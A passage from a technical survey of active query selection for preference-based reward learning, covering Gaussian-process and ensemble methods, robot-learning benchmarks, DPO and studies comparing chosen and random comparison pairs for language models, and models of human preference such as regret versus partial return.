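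The relevance vote creates a similar risk for people with unusual tastes. The researchers prompt the language model to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to mark unclear cases as irrelevant. For someone with an uncommon preference, the method may therefore start with a prior that treats the feature they care about as irrelevant. The method does not revise its grouping of the features as answers come in, although the researchers describe doing so as a natural next step.

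People may also fail to ignore the other features. Suppose trajectory A stays 1 unit further from the person than B, but B keeps the cup 2 units more upright. Someone with a weight of 0.4 on distance and 0.6 on uprightness will pick B 69% of the time. If the learner's model attributes that choice to distance alone, it will count as evidence that they want the robot closer to people. The selection rule can produce such pairs because, with the other coefficients at zero, differences in the other features don't affect which pair is selected.

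The strong results with explanations suggest that participants mostly followed the instruction, at least for ten questions about one named feature, but one participant was unsure how much priority to give that feature. Showing pairs that closely match on every other feature would make the answers safer to interpret, even if people don't follow the instruction. Merker and colleagues propose asking people to consider more features as the neglected ones become clear, but they have not tested when to change the instruction or whether changing it partway through would confuse people.

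## Selecting queries when the reward is a Gaussian process or a neural network

Most of the selection rules described so far rely on a reward that is a weighted sum of features, which cannot express a preference for a middle value of a feature. Suppose a person likes to cruise at 25 metres per second and dislikes going slower or faster. If speed is a feature, a positive weight makes the fastest drive the best, and a negative weight makes the slowest the best. The designer can add the square of the speed as a second feature, since −(v − 25)² equals 50v − v² minus a constant, but this requires guessing the shape of the preference before asking the first question.

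### Replacing the weights with a Gaussian process

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, removed the need to guess. They kept the features but replaced the weights with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any answers, the rewards of any group of drives follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance of two rewards depends on the distance between the drives' features, a and b:

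k(a, b) = exp(−θ |a − b|²)

With θ = 0.5, the rewards of two drives have a correlation of 0.61 if the drives are one unit apart and 0.01 if they are three units apart. Similar drives are therefore likely to have similar rewards, but the shape of the function is otherwise left open. Adding a constant to every reward would not change any answer, so the researchers also set the reward at one arbitrary point to zero, which subtracts a second term from the formula.

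The response model is Thurstone's, with normally distributed errors. After an answer, the exact belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so the learner uses the *Laplace approximation*. It finds the most probable rewards for all the drives shown so far, then replaces the belief with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature there. This gives an expected reward and a margin of uncertainty for every drive, including those nobody has judged.

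Computing information gain takes more thought than before. With a weighted sum, the learner can draw a set of weights once and use it to score every query. A random function has no such short description, so the learner would have to sample rewards again for each pair of drives. Bıyık and colleagues avoid sampling, because the answer depends only on the difference between two rewards. Under the belief, this difference has a normal distribution with some mean μ and variance

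g = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Let s² be the variance of the person's errors, F the cumulative normal distribution and H(p) the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability p. Then

gain ≈ H( F( μ / √(s² + g) ) ) − √( c / (c + g) ) · exp( −μ² / (2(c + g)) ), where c ≈ 1.09 s²

As before, the first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer and the second is the person's own. (The second term printed in the paper corresponds to errors with half this variance. It can therefore show a gain even when the learner already knows both rewards exactly. The version here matches the response model.)

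Suppose the learner expects two drives to be equally good, with a standard deviation of 1 for each reward, and s² is also 1. If the drives have little in common, g is 2 and the learner gains 0.41 bits from the query. If they are so alike that their rewards have a correlation of 0.99, g is 0.02 and the learner gains only 0.01 bits. It learns nothing from comparing two identical drives, so this rule avoids the useless query that volume removal can favour.

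### What the Gaussian process gained

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, tossing and swimming, with a program answering up to 200 queries. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a weighted sum, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. The weighted-sum model learned faster when the true reward was a weighted sum, but the Gaussian process caught up in driving and tossing, which had four and two features respectively. In swimming, where the ten features were raw positions, speeds and torques averaged over time, the Gaussian process was still behind after 200 queries.

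Choosing queries by information gain also beat choosing them at random, but this result depends on the test set. Most trajectories made from random actions are dull, with the car shuffling back and forth or the robot missing the object. The researchers therefore tested on a small, varied set of trajectories. They warn that with a large test set, random queries can look as good or better, because most of the test trajectories then show the same dull behaviour as the random queries.

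In the user study, ten people taught a Fetch robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets, which each person had scored from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. The best shot under a weighted sum of speed and angle always lies near a corner of the range, so a weighted sum could not represent a preference for a target in the middle. Each person answered 15 queries for each of three methods, and five random queries as a test.

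| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen queries | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen queries was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < .05). The task made a low score for the weighted sum almost certain. The comparison with random queries is more informative, and it is one of the few in this area with real people. However, it is small, with accuracy measured on 50 test answers per method.

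Choosing each query took about 83 seconds because the learner scored every pair from a pool of 1,000 trajectories, nearly half a million pairs in all. The journal version adds a faster rule for cases where only the best trajectory matters. One option is always the trajectory with the highest expected reward so far, so the learner searches only for the other, and choosing a query took 0.12 seconds.

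Over 50 simulated runs per task, the faster rule found good trajectories soonest in driving and swimming. In driving, the full search eventually found better ones, probably because the faster rule sometimes skipped a region whose estimated reward was too low. The faster rule was also bad at learning the reward as a whole. Thompson sampling took even less time, a few thousandths of a second, but did worse than the other two methods in driving and, eventually, in swimming. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it tends to pair trajectories with similar rewards, which makes the answers noisy.

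### When there are too many features or answers

A Gaussian process becomes slow as answers accumulate, because the learner has to invert a matrix with two rows for every comparison, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* tested a learner with a Gaussian process on queries in which a program compared points on a mathematical function. The learner got through only about 850 queries in ten hours, and with ten dimensions it ran out of memory after 650. The memory failure probably had more to do with that piece of software than with Gaussian processes, since the matrix for 650 comparisons takes up only about 14 megabytes. A Gaussian process also needs a short list of good features.

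A neural network can work from raw states and handle many thousands of answers. Christiano and colleagues used between several hundred and several thousand queries per task in 2017, and most of the recent experiments stay within that range. Bıyık and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that networks typically need tens of thousands of queries.

In the 2017 loop of Christiano and colleagues, the policy trains on the reward learned so far, and its new behaviour supplies the clips for the next comparisons. They trained an *ensemble* of several networks, each learning from the answers with some random variation. Each network predicted how likely the person was to prefer the first clip in a pair, and the learner asked about the pairs on which these predictions varied most. They also tried choosing pairs at random, and the paper on Bayesian preference inference notes that choosing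 by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks.

### Why disagreement is only a rough guide

Disagreement and information gain are both zero when every network predicts the same probability, even if that probability is one half, but they can rank queries differently. Suppose an ensemble has two networks. For one pair of clips, one network gives the first clip a 40% chance of winning and the other gives it 60%. For another pair, the predictions are 81% and 99%. The variance is larger for the first pair (0.010 against 0.008), but if each network is equally likely to be right, the information gain is 0.03 bits for the first query and 0.08 bits for the second. When probabilities are near 0 or 1, a small difference between them reflects a large difference in reward.

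A worse problem is that a handful of networks may represent the belief badly. They learn from the same answers and can converge on nearly the same function, including the same mistakes. When they all share a mistake, their predictions agree, so the learner doesn't choose queries that would expose it. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) show this in *PB²* on a simple map that an agent has to cross. The networks in the ensemble learned very similar rewards, and agents trained on each of them took overlapping paths.

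In simulated walking tasks, training several agents, each on its own network, worked about as well as training one agent on one network. Driss and colleagues conclude that an ordinary ensemble represents uncertainty no better than a single network, although their navigation results are more favorable to ensembles.

A query can also be informative about the reward without helping to improve the policy. A robot learning to walk falls over at first, and clips of those falls stay in its store of past experience. The networks may disagree about which of two falls is better, and an answer would resolve the disagreement, but it wouldn't help a robot that can already stand. QPA, a method Hu and colleagues published in 2024, therefore takes its queries from the current policy's recent behaviour.

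QPA chooses its queries at random from that recent behaviour. Driss and colleagues call QPA the state of the art and find it odd that random choice does so well after so much research on selecting queries. One explanation is that restricting the clips to relevant behaviour already achieves most of what a selection rule should. But a policy stuck on a mediocre solution then generates only questions about that solution. In one example from Driss and colleagues, QPA and their own method began with the same four answers and learned the same wrong preference for one corner of the map. After 20 answers, QPA still favoured that corner.

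### Testing with simulated teachers

Researchers rarely test these methods with people, because a single comparison of methods may need hundreds of thousands of answers. Instead, they use a program that knows the true reward and picks the clip with the higher reward. If the program always answers correctly, every query is equally easy, which hides one of the main differences between selection rules. Lee and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated teachers can be imperfect.

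Driss and colleagues modelled their teacher on one from B-Pref. It answers at random when the true rewards, R₁ and R₂, are close:

|R₁ − R₂| < ε · max(R₁, R₂)

With ε = 0.1, the teacher guesses between clips worth 100 and 92 but picks correctly between clips worth 100 and 88. With a perfect teacher, their method and QPA performed about equally well on the walking tasks. But at ε = 0.1, on a task with a two-legged walker, their method scored about 750, QPA about 400, and PEBBLE, an earlier method from Lee's group, about 350.

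Uncertainty-based rules have also had mixed results. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such rules beat random selection on complex tasks. In the paper's own experiments on six robot tasks, however, PEBBLE selected the queries whose answers were least predictable and ended with an average success rate of 53%, the same as QPA. The two methods differ in more than how they choose queries, so their equal scores do not show that their selection rules are equally good.

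All the experiments in the rest of this section also used programs to answer the queries, and hardly any tested an otherwise identical method that chose its queries at random.

### Making the two clips look different

SENIOR selects queries without using the reward networks. It draws random pairs of clips and keeps the 30% with the most movement. It measures movement by estimating how densely the positions of the robot's gripper cluster within each clip, since a gripper that hardly moves produces a dense cluster. From these pairs, it picks the ones whose two clips differ most in the direction the gripper moves. Ni and colleagues argue that people can compare such clips easily and that clips with movement are more likely to relate to the task.

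SENIOR measures the direction of a movement by the main axis along which the gripper's positions spread out. This axis does not show which way the gripper travelled along it, so two parallel movements can count as opposite.

SENIOR also changes how the robot explores. It gives the policy a bonus reward for reaching positions that are common in the clips people preferred but rare in the robot's recent experience.

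The tests used six tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or a window, with 250 to 1,000 answers per task. SENIOR raised the average success rate from 54% to 97% when added to a method called MRN, and from 53% to 86% when added to PEBBLE. Either part of SENIOR alone also improved on MRN. On the door-lock task, SENIOR came close to 100% success with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Ni and colleagues then ran policies trained in simulation on a real arm. The policy trained with SENIOR opened a door in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 for the best of the others.

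These large gains do not test the main argument for the rule. The program that answered the queries could compare two motionless clips as easily as any others, so the gains must have come from more useful answers and better exploration. People might benefit more. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success on the door-lock task fell sharply, so easier queries could matter a good deal.

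### Training several agents

The method of Driss and colleagues, PB², gets different clips by training three agents to behave differently. The first simply maximizes the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus for being recognizable:

r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s)

Here r is the learned reward, and q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, shown only the state s, assigns to agent i having visited it. The logarithm of q(i | s) is −1.10 if the network gives three agents equal probability, and −0.11 if it gives agent i a probability of 90%. An agent therefore receives a larger bonus for visiting states that the others don't. It receives the bonus only while its total learned reward is at least 90% of the first agent's, which keeps the variety within behaviour that the person seems to like.

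Driss and colleagues tested it on two navigation tasks with very few answers. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better. The last column gives the scores of several agents trained on an ordinary ensemble, without the bonus.

| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open map | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −321 |
| Open map | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −168 |
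| Open map | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −214 |
| Open map | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 73 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 118 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 107 |

PB² had the best average in six of the eight rows. On the open map, it beat QPA, the closest method to a random baseline, by nearly 200 points with four answers, but QPA was ahead with ten. The ensemble also beat QPA on that map with four to eight answers. Scores varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of up to 165 points, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The walking test with an imperfect teacher, which used ten runs, is stronger evidence for PB².

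### Bringing back a belief over weights

Another approach replaces the ensemble with a better estimate of uncertainty. The last layer of a reward network computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* trains the network as usual, then applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer only, which has about 512 weights in its largest test. The learner again has a belief over the weights of a weighted sum, but the network has learned the features. This takes little computation, but it treats those features as certain, so the belief does not reflect the possibility that the network has learned to ignore something the person cares about.

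The learner draws a reward from this belief, takes the candidate that scores highest under that reward and finds a rival for it, using the α described earlier to balance strong rivals against uncertain ones. In the main test, a program compared points on the Rosenbrock function, whose lowest point lies in a narrow curved valley. With two dimensions, the method's final error was 44% lower than that of a learner with a Gaussian process. With ten dimensions, it completed all 4,000 queries. The method needed the fewest queries with an even balance, α = 0.5. The paper compares chosen queries with random ones only for a small language model, where the reward's accuracy was 60% with chosen queries and 56% with random ones.

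Schlaginhaufen and colleagues return to a weighted sum of known features but learn the policy by reinforcement learning. Their learner repeatedly draws a reward from its belief, trains a policy for it, and pairs the resulting trajectories with those of a reference policy. It collects many such pairs before asking about any. It then selects among them by *D-optimal design*, a classical method for planning experiments, which aims to make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible:

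V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

Each x is the difference in features between the two trajectories of a selected pair, and λI is a starting value. With two features and λ = 1, two queries with x = (2, 0) give a determinant of 9, while one query with x = (2, 0) and one with x = (0, 2) give 25. The rule therefore favours large differences in directions that earlier queries have not covered.

The learner adds the best remaining pair at each step and stops once the determinant is as large as it would be after one question about every pair. The person answers only the chosen pairs, which may be few. Because the matrix does not depend on the answers, a question whose answer is already obvious counts as much as one whose answer is uncertain.

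In theory, the total reward lost during learning grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The proof does not guarantee fewer queries in the worst case. The main experiment was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Over ten runs, the version with selected queries performed best and used far fewer queries than a version that queried every pair. No version queried the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so the experiment does not show how much the selection contributed.

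### Planning for useful experience

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose actions as well as queries. The robot learns a model of how its surroundings respond and uses it to simulate trajectories. It picks the trajectory with the highest sum of predicted reward and separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the surroundings, and the long-term value of the final state. The robot therefore gathers experience of behaviour that looks both promising and unfamiliar. Once it stops receiving answers to its queries, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

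Their rule for choosing queries is surprising. For each pair of clips, every network in the ensemble predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first one, and the score is

average of the predictions + standard deviation of the predictions

As printed, the rule favours questions that the learner can already answer. It gives a score of 1.00 to a pair whose first clip is almost sure to win, with an average predicted probability of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. It gives only 0.8 to a pair on which two networks predict 0.2 and 0.8. But the answer to the first query provides at most 0.08 bits of information, while the answer to the second provides 0.28.

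The query rule still raised average success over the whole of training from 69.3% to 76.1% on ten Meta-World tasks, with between 500 and 10,000 answers per task. On difficult tasks, it also beat choosing queries by disagreement and choosing those with the least predictable answers. Choosing the least predictable answers gave an average success of 0.1% at opening a door. One possible reason is that every pair selected by the rule contains a clip the learner rates well above the other, so each answer tests behaviour that the policy is about to imitate.

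Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered average success to 69.8%, while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered it only to 75.5%. Removing all the bonuses and the query rule lowered it to 62.6%, about the same as two earlier methods that do not plan ahead. So most of the benefit of planning under uncertainty in these tests came from learning how the environment works, which does not require anyone to answer queries.

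The number of answers remains a problem. Christiano and colleagues reported three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 500 answers take 25 to 42 minutes, and 10,000 take 8 to 14 hours. The task that used 10,000 answers was hammering in a nail, and the robot's success rate averaged 30% over training.

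## Selecting comparisons to train language models

A preference query for a language model has the same parts as one for a car. The prompt is the scenario, two responses take the place of the two drives, and a judge picks the better response. Developers can use the judge's choices to train a reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots, and then train the language model to score well under it. Or they can train the language model on the choices directly, usually with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

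### How DPO uses an answer

A language model π gives every response y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). Training with a reward model usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally a copy of the model before training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

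r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a query answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, where σ is the logistic function:

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

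Lowering this loss increases the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model. Suppose β, which is not the rationality coefficient of earlier sections, is 0.1. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10, the loss falls to 0.05. In a 300-word response, a rise of 20 makes each word only about 7% more probable on average.

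### What changes when the options are text

Language models generate new responses in seconds, and nearly all are fluent, so the learner rarely needs to synthesize a query by optimization. Instead, it samples several responses, either from the model in training or from a collection of models, and picks two to compare. The model has also learned much about good answers from its original training text, so the labels may only need to steer it toward giving them.

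The judge is often another AI. For example, a language model produced the labels in UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts that three of the studies below use. AI labels are cheap, and fatigue doesn't limit how many can be collected. Choosing the questions well therefore saves less than it would with people, and the computing needed to choose them matters more.

### A test against random pairs

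*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing the pairs is worth the effort. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions, using 10,000 examples for each goal. During training, each model generated several responses per prompt, an AI judge compared some of the pairs, and DPO updated the model. The researchers compared picking the pairs at random with picking them actively, using the same number of labels for both.

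The active version adapts a rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) and has two stages:

1. Keep the prompts with the highest *entropy*, which are those where the model's own responses have the lowest probability on average.
2. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, pick the ones with the largest difference in β log(π/π_ref), the reward implied by the model itself.

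Oh and colleagues then measured the *win rate*, which is how often the judge prefers the model's response after DPO to its response before. They also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, because the win rate can rise while general ability falls. They ran each of 27 combinations of goal, judge and model three times. The table gives the averages for five of them.

| Goal, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, selected (points) |
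|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random pairs gave a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations. These included all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family, the best judges, where active selection lowered the win rate by 3 to 19 percentage points. Active selection also took 181 seconds per round of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

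The twentyfold difference in time is small in absolute terms. If each round labels a batch of 64 pairs, active selection adds under three seconds per pair, less than a person would need to read two responses. The stronger objection to active selection is that it produced no consistent gain.

Active selection may have helped prevent training from collapsing, but the evidence is thin. Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models, sometimes collapsed when it trained for harmlessness on random pairs, and in one case it ended up producing only empty responses. With active selection, its accuracy held steady. But its average loss of 9.55 points with random pairs had a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what one failed run and two normal ones would produce. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with active selection. In one of those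 three, random pairs caused no loss.

The study tested only one selection rule, and AI judges gave all the labels. The rule's entropy estimate adds up over the words of a response, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the second stage cannot distinguish between pairs. Later, the second stage picks the pairs whose answers the model predicts most confidently. *CoAct* (2026) uses the same 2024 method as a baseline but implements the second stage to pick the pairs the model is *least* certain about. The results of Oh and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about rules that select uncertain answers.

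### When choosing the pair saved labels

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got a more favourable result with a different pool and different rules. Thirty models from 12 families answered each UltraFeedback prompt. A set of small networks estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked one pair per prompt, and a large language model judged it. The researchers then used each set of judged pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

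The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on scores from 0 to 1. The researchers consider a difference meaningful if it is at least 0.008 for the language model or 0.02 for the reward model.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Language model, four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
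| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap in quality that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | One response that may be the best and one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response over a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

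The two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, aim to select pairs with a large gap in quality. DPO produced a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full set chosen without active selection.

The saving applies to labels but not to computing, because 30 models have to answer every prompt. About two thirds of DeltaUCB's lead over random pairs on the language benchmarks came from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses. DeltaUCB had no lead on a test of following precise instructions. The result also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did very well once there were enough of them.

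Random pairs may be hard to beat because responses from a single small model are often similar in quality, which leaves few large gaps to find. Oh and colleagues suggest instead that a model's own responses already form a varied pool. That explanation is less likely, because the pool from 30 models is even more varied, and the right selection rule helped a great deal there.

### Choosing the prompt

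A learner can also save labels by skipping whole prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generate five responses to each prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the probability that each response would be preferred to each of the others. The prompt's *preference variance* is the variance of these probabilities. It is 0 if every pair is evenly matched and approaches 0.25 if every pair has a clear winner.

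The measure uses all five responses, not just the best and worst. If four responses have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of 4, the variance is 0.09. If the rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the largest gap is still 4, but the variance is 0.13.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO loss gradient for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This is a good reason to skip prompts with almost no variance, but a weaker reason to seek out those with high variance, because the bound doesn't guarantee a large gradient, and a large gradient may not be helpful.

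In their main experiment, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on half the prompts from each of two datasets. Models trained on the half with the highest variance scored at least as well as models trained on a random half in all 12 comparisons, and 1.6 percentage points higher on average. Each score had a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single difference.

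They also report that training on only the top tenth of UltraFeedback prompts gave a final win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full set. Using only that tenth would save nine labels in ten. But they did not train on a random tenth for comparison, and the full-data model stopped improving about two thirds of the way through, so much of the data may have been redundant whichever prompts were chosen. An AI judge produced these labels, which they describe as human annotations.

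### Near-ties or large gaps?

These results conflict with the usual advice to avoid questions whose answers the learner can already predict, which favours near-ties.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives this idea its most careful form. It assumes a fixed list of response pairs and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. For each pair, the learner has an estimate m of the difference in reward and a margin of error D. It asks about the pair with the largest

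D − |m|

Suppose the estimate for one pair is 3 ± 2 and for another 0.3 ± 0.8. The first estimate is more uncertain, but its whole interval is above zero, so the winner of that pair is settled. The first pair scores −1 and the second scores 0.5, so the learner queries the second. The D-optimal design described earlier doesn't account for where the interval lies and could select the first.

The paper proves a bound on the number of labels for a more elaborate version of the rule. The bound depends on how close the actual pairs are to ties, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 pairs, each depending on its own weight, and the difference in reward is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly keeps querying all the pairs until the last is settled, which takes on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels.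 The D − |m| rule stops querying a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

This is also the only one of these studies to use recorded human choices, which came from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The learner fitted only the weights on features from a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, with the same number of labels, it predicted held-out choices more accurately using the rule than using any of five alternatives, including random selection. Selecting only the comparisons with the smallest estimated differences made learning slower at first. On artificial data where the near-ties all depended on the same direction, this method did worst because the learner learned almost nothing about the other directions.

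Other researchers recommend the opposite. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs with large and consistent gaps in reward. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that pairs with small gaps trained models poorly, but the widest gap wasn't best either. Training worked best when the rejected response's reward was about two standard deviations below the average, rather than at the minimum.

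In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO on pairs of a correct program and one that failed its tests. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems when the failed programs came from a model of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a model with about 1 billion parameters. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the main part of the task wrong, whereas one that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, still has most of what the model should learn in common with the correct program. Gibberish of the same length added little, so the wrong answer still has to resemble an attempt at the task.

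#### Does the goal explain the conflict?

The two sides could both be right, since near-ties might be better for estimating a reward and large gaps for improving a language model. If so, rules that select for uncertainty should score higher than other rules in the reward-model column of the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table and lower in the other column.

InfoMax produced a worse language model than random pairs did, but a slightly better reward model, with a lead just below the researchers' threshold. The goal therefore does make a difference, but it accounts for only part of the conflict, because DeltaUCB, which seeks large gaps, also produced the best reward model.

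Label noise probably accounts for more. When DPO begins, every pair has the same weight, and the label determines only the direction of the update. If two responses differ by 0.2 in reward and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, about 55 labels in 100 will move the model in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, a net gain of 10. If the responses differ by 3, the split is 95 to 5 and the net gain is 90. The label for the second pair carries at most 0.29 bits because it is so easy to predict, which makes the pair a poor query even though it is a good training example. This is also why DeltaQwen can do without a judge. It assumes the large model's response is better, and that assumption is usually right.

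The same arithmetic applies to a reward network at the start of training, which may be why large gaps helped there too. The theory that favours near-ties instead assumes that the features are fixed, so the learner only has to weight them, and that the learner succeeds only if it also gets the closest pairs right. A developer who needs to rank several strong responses is in a similar position, unlike one who needs to steer a model away from bad responses.

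Two responses may be nearly tied because they are very different but equally good, or because they say the same thing. Near-copies teach the learner little, as with near-identical drives, so a near-tie is the better question only when the responses really differ. The D − |m| rule accounts for this, because the margin of error is small for near-copies, but a rule based only on the predicted gap does not.

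#### Asking about one pair and training on another

DPO uses each pair as both a question and a training example, but a learner with a separate reward model doesn't have to. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) separates these uses. Its 9-billion-parameter language model generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the learner asks about the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small reward networks disagrees most, much as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. For one prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, this rule selected "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

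The learner updates the reward model with the answer, then trains the language model partly on other pairs, including the pair of responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It can therefore query comparisons it is uncertain about and still train on pairs whose estimated rewards differ widely.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on human choices. Crediting most of the tenfold reduction in labels to the choice of questions would require more evidence, because the ordinary method collected all its labels on responses from the original language model, while the new one kept updating both the language model and its reward model as labels arrived. A fairer baseline also updates continuously but asks about two of the 16 responses at random. Choosing pairs by disagreement also outperformed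 this baseline, but the tenfold figure does not measure that improvement.

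## How a learned reward goes wrong and how to check it

Good questions and honest answers can still produce a reward that makes a machine behave badly. The learning algorithm may misinterpret the answers or combine answers from people who want different things. It may also learn from clips in which the wrong feature happens to predict the right choice. These faults show up in different ways, and the usual measures of success fail to detect some of the faults.

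### When people judge more than the clip shows

The standard response model assumes that people usually pick the clip with the higher reward. When a machine collects reward step by step, the reward of a clip is the sum over its steps, or its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by its *regret* instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. (The maximum-regret rule uses the same word for the loss from acting on the wrong weights.) If every action has a predictable result,

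regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

where V is the most reward the machine could still collect from a given state.

Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination and each move gives a reward of −1, so V(start) is −5. Picking up a coin gives a reward of +1, and the coin then disappears.

| Clip of two moves | Reward collected | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | −3 | 0 |
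| Away from it | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Away from it, picking up two coins | 0 | −7 | 2 |

The first two clips collect the same reward, so the partial-return model predicts an even split between them. The regret model predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time. Between the first and third clips, the models predict opposite preferences. The partial-return model predicts that people will pick the coins 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will pick the direct route equally often.

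Clips in the same query usually share a starting state, so V(start) cancels and the two models differ only by V(end). The models agree when both clips run to the end of the task, because no reward remains to be collected. The risk is greatest with short clips, which many methods use to keep queries quick. The models can also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Regret then compares each action with the best one available at the time, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

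Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online and found that the regret model predicted their choices better, though neither model predicted them well. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, with its rewards expressed in dollars, and each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means that they typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

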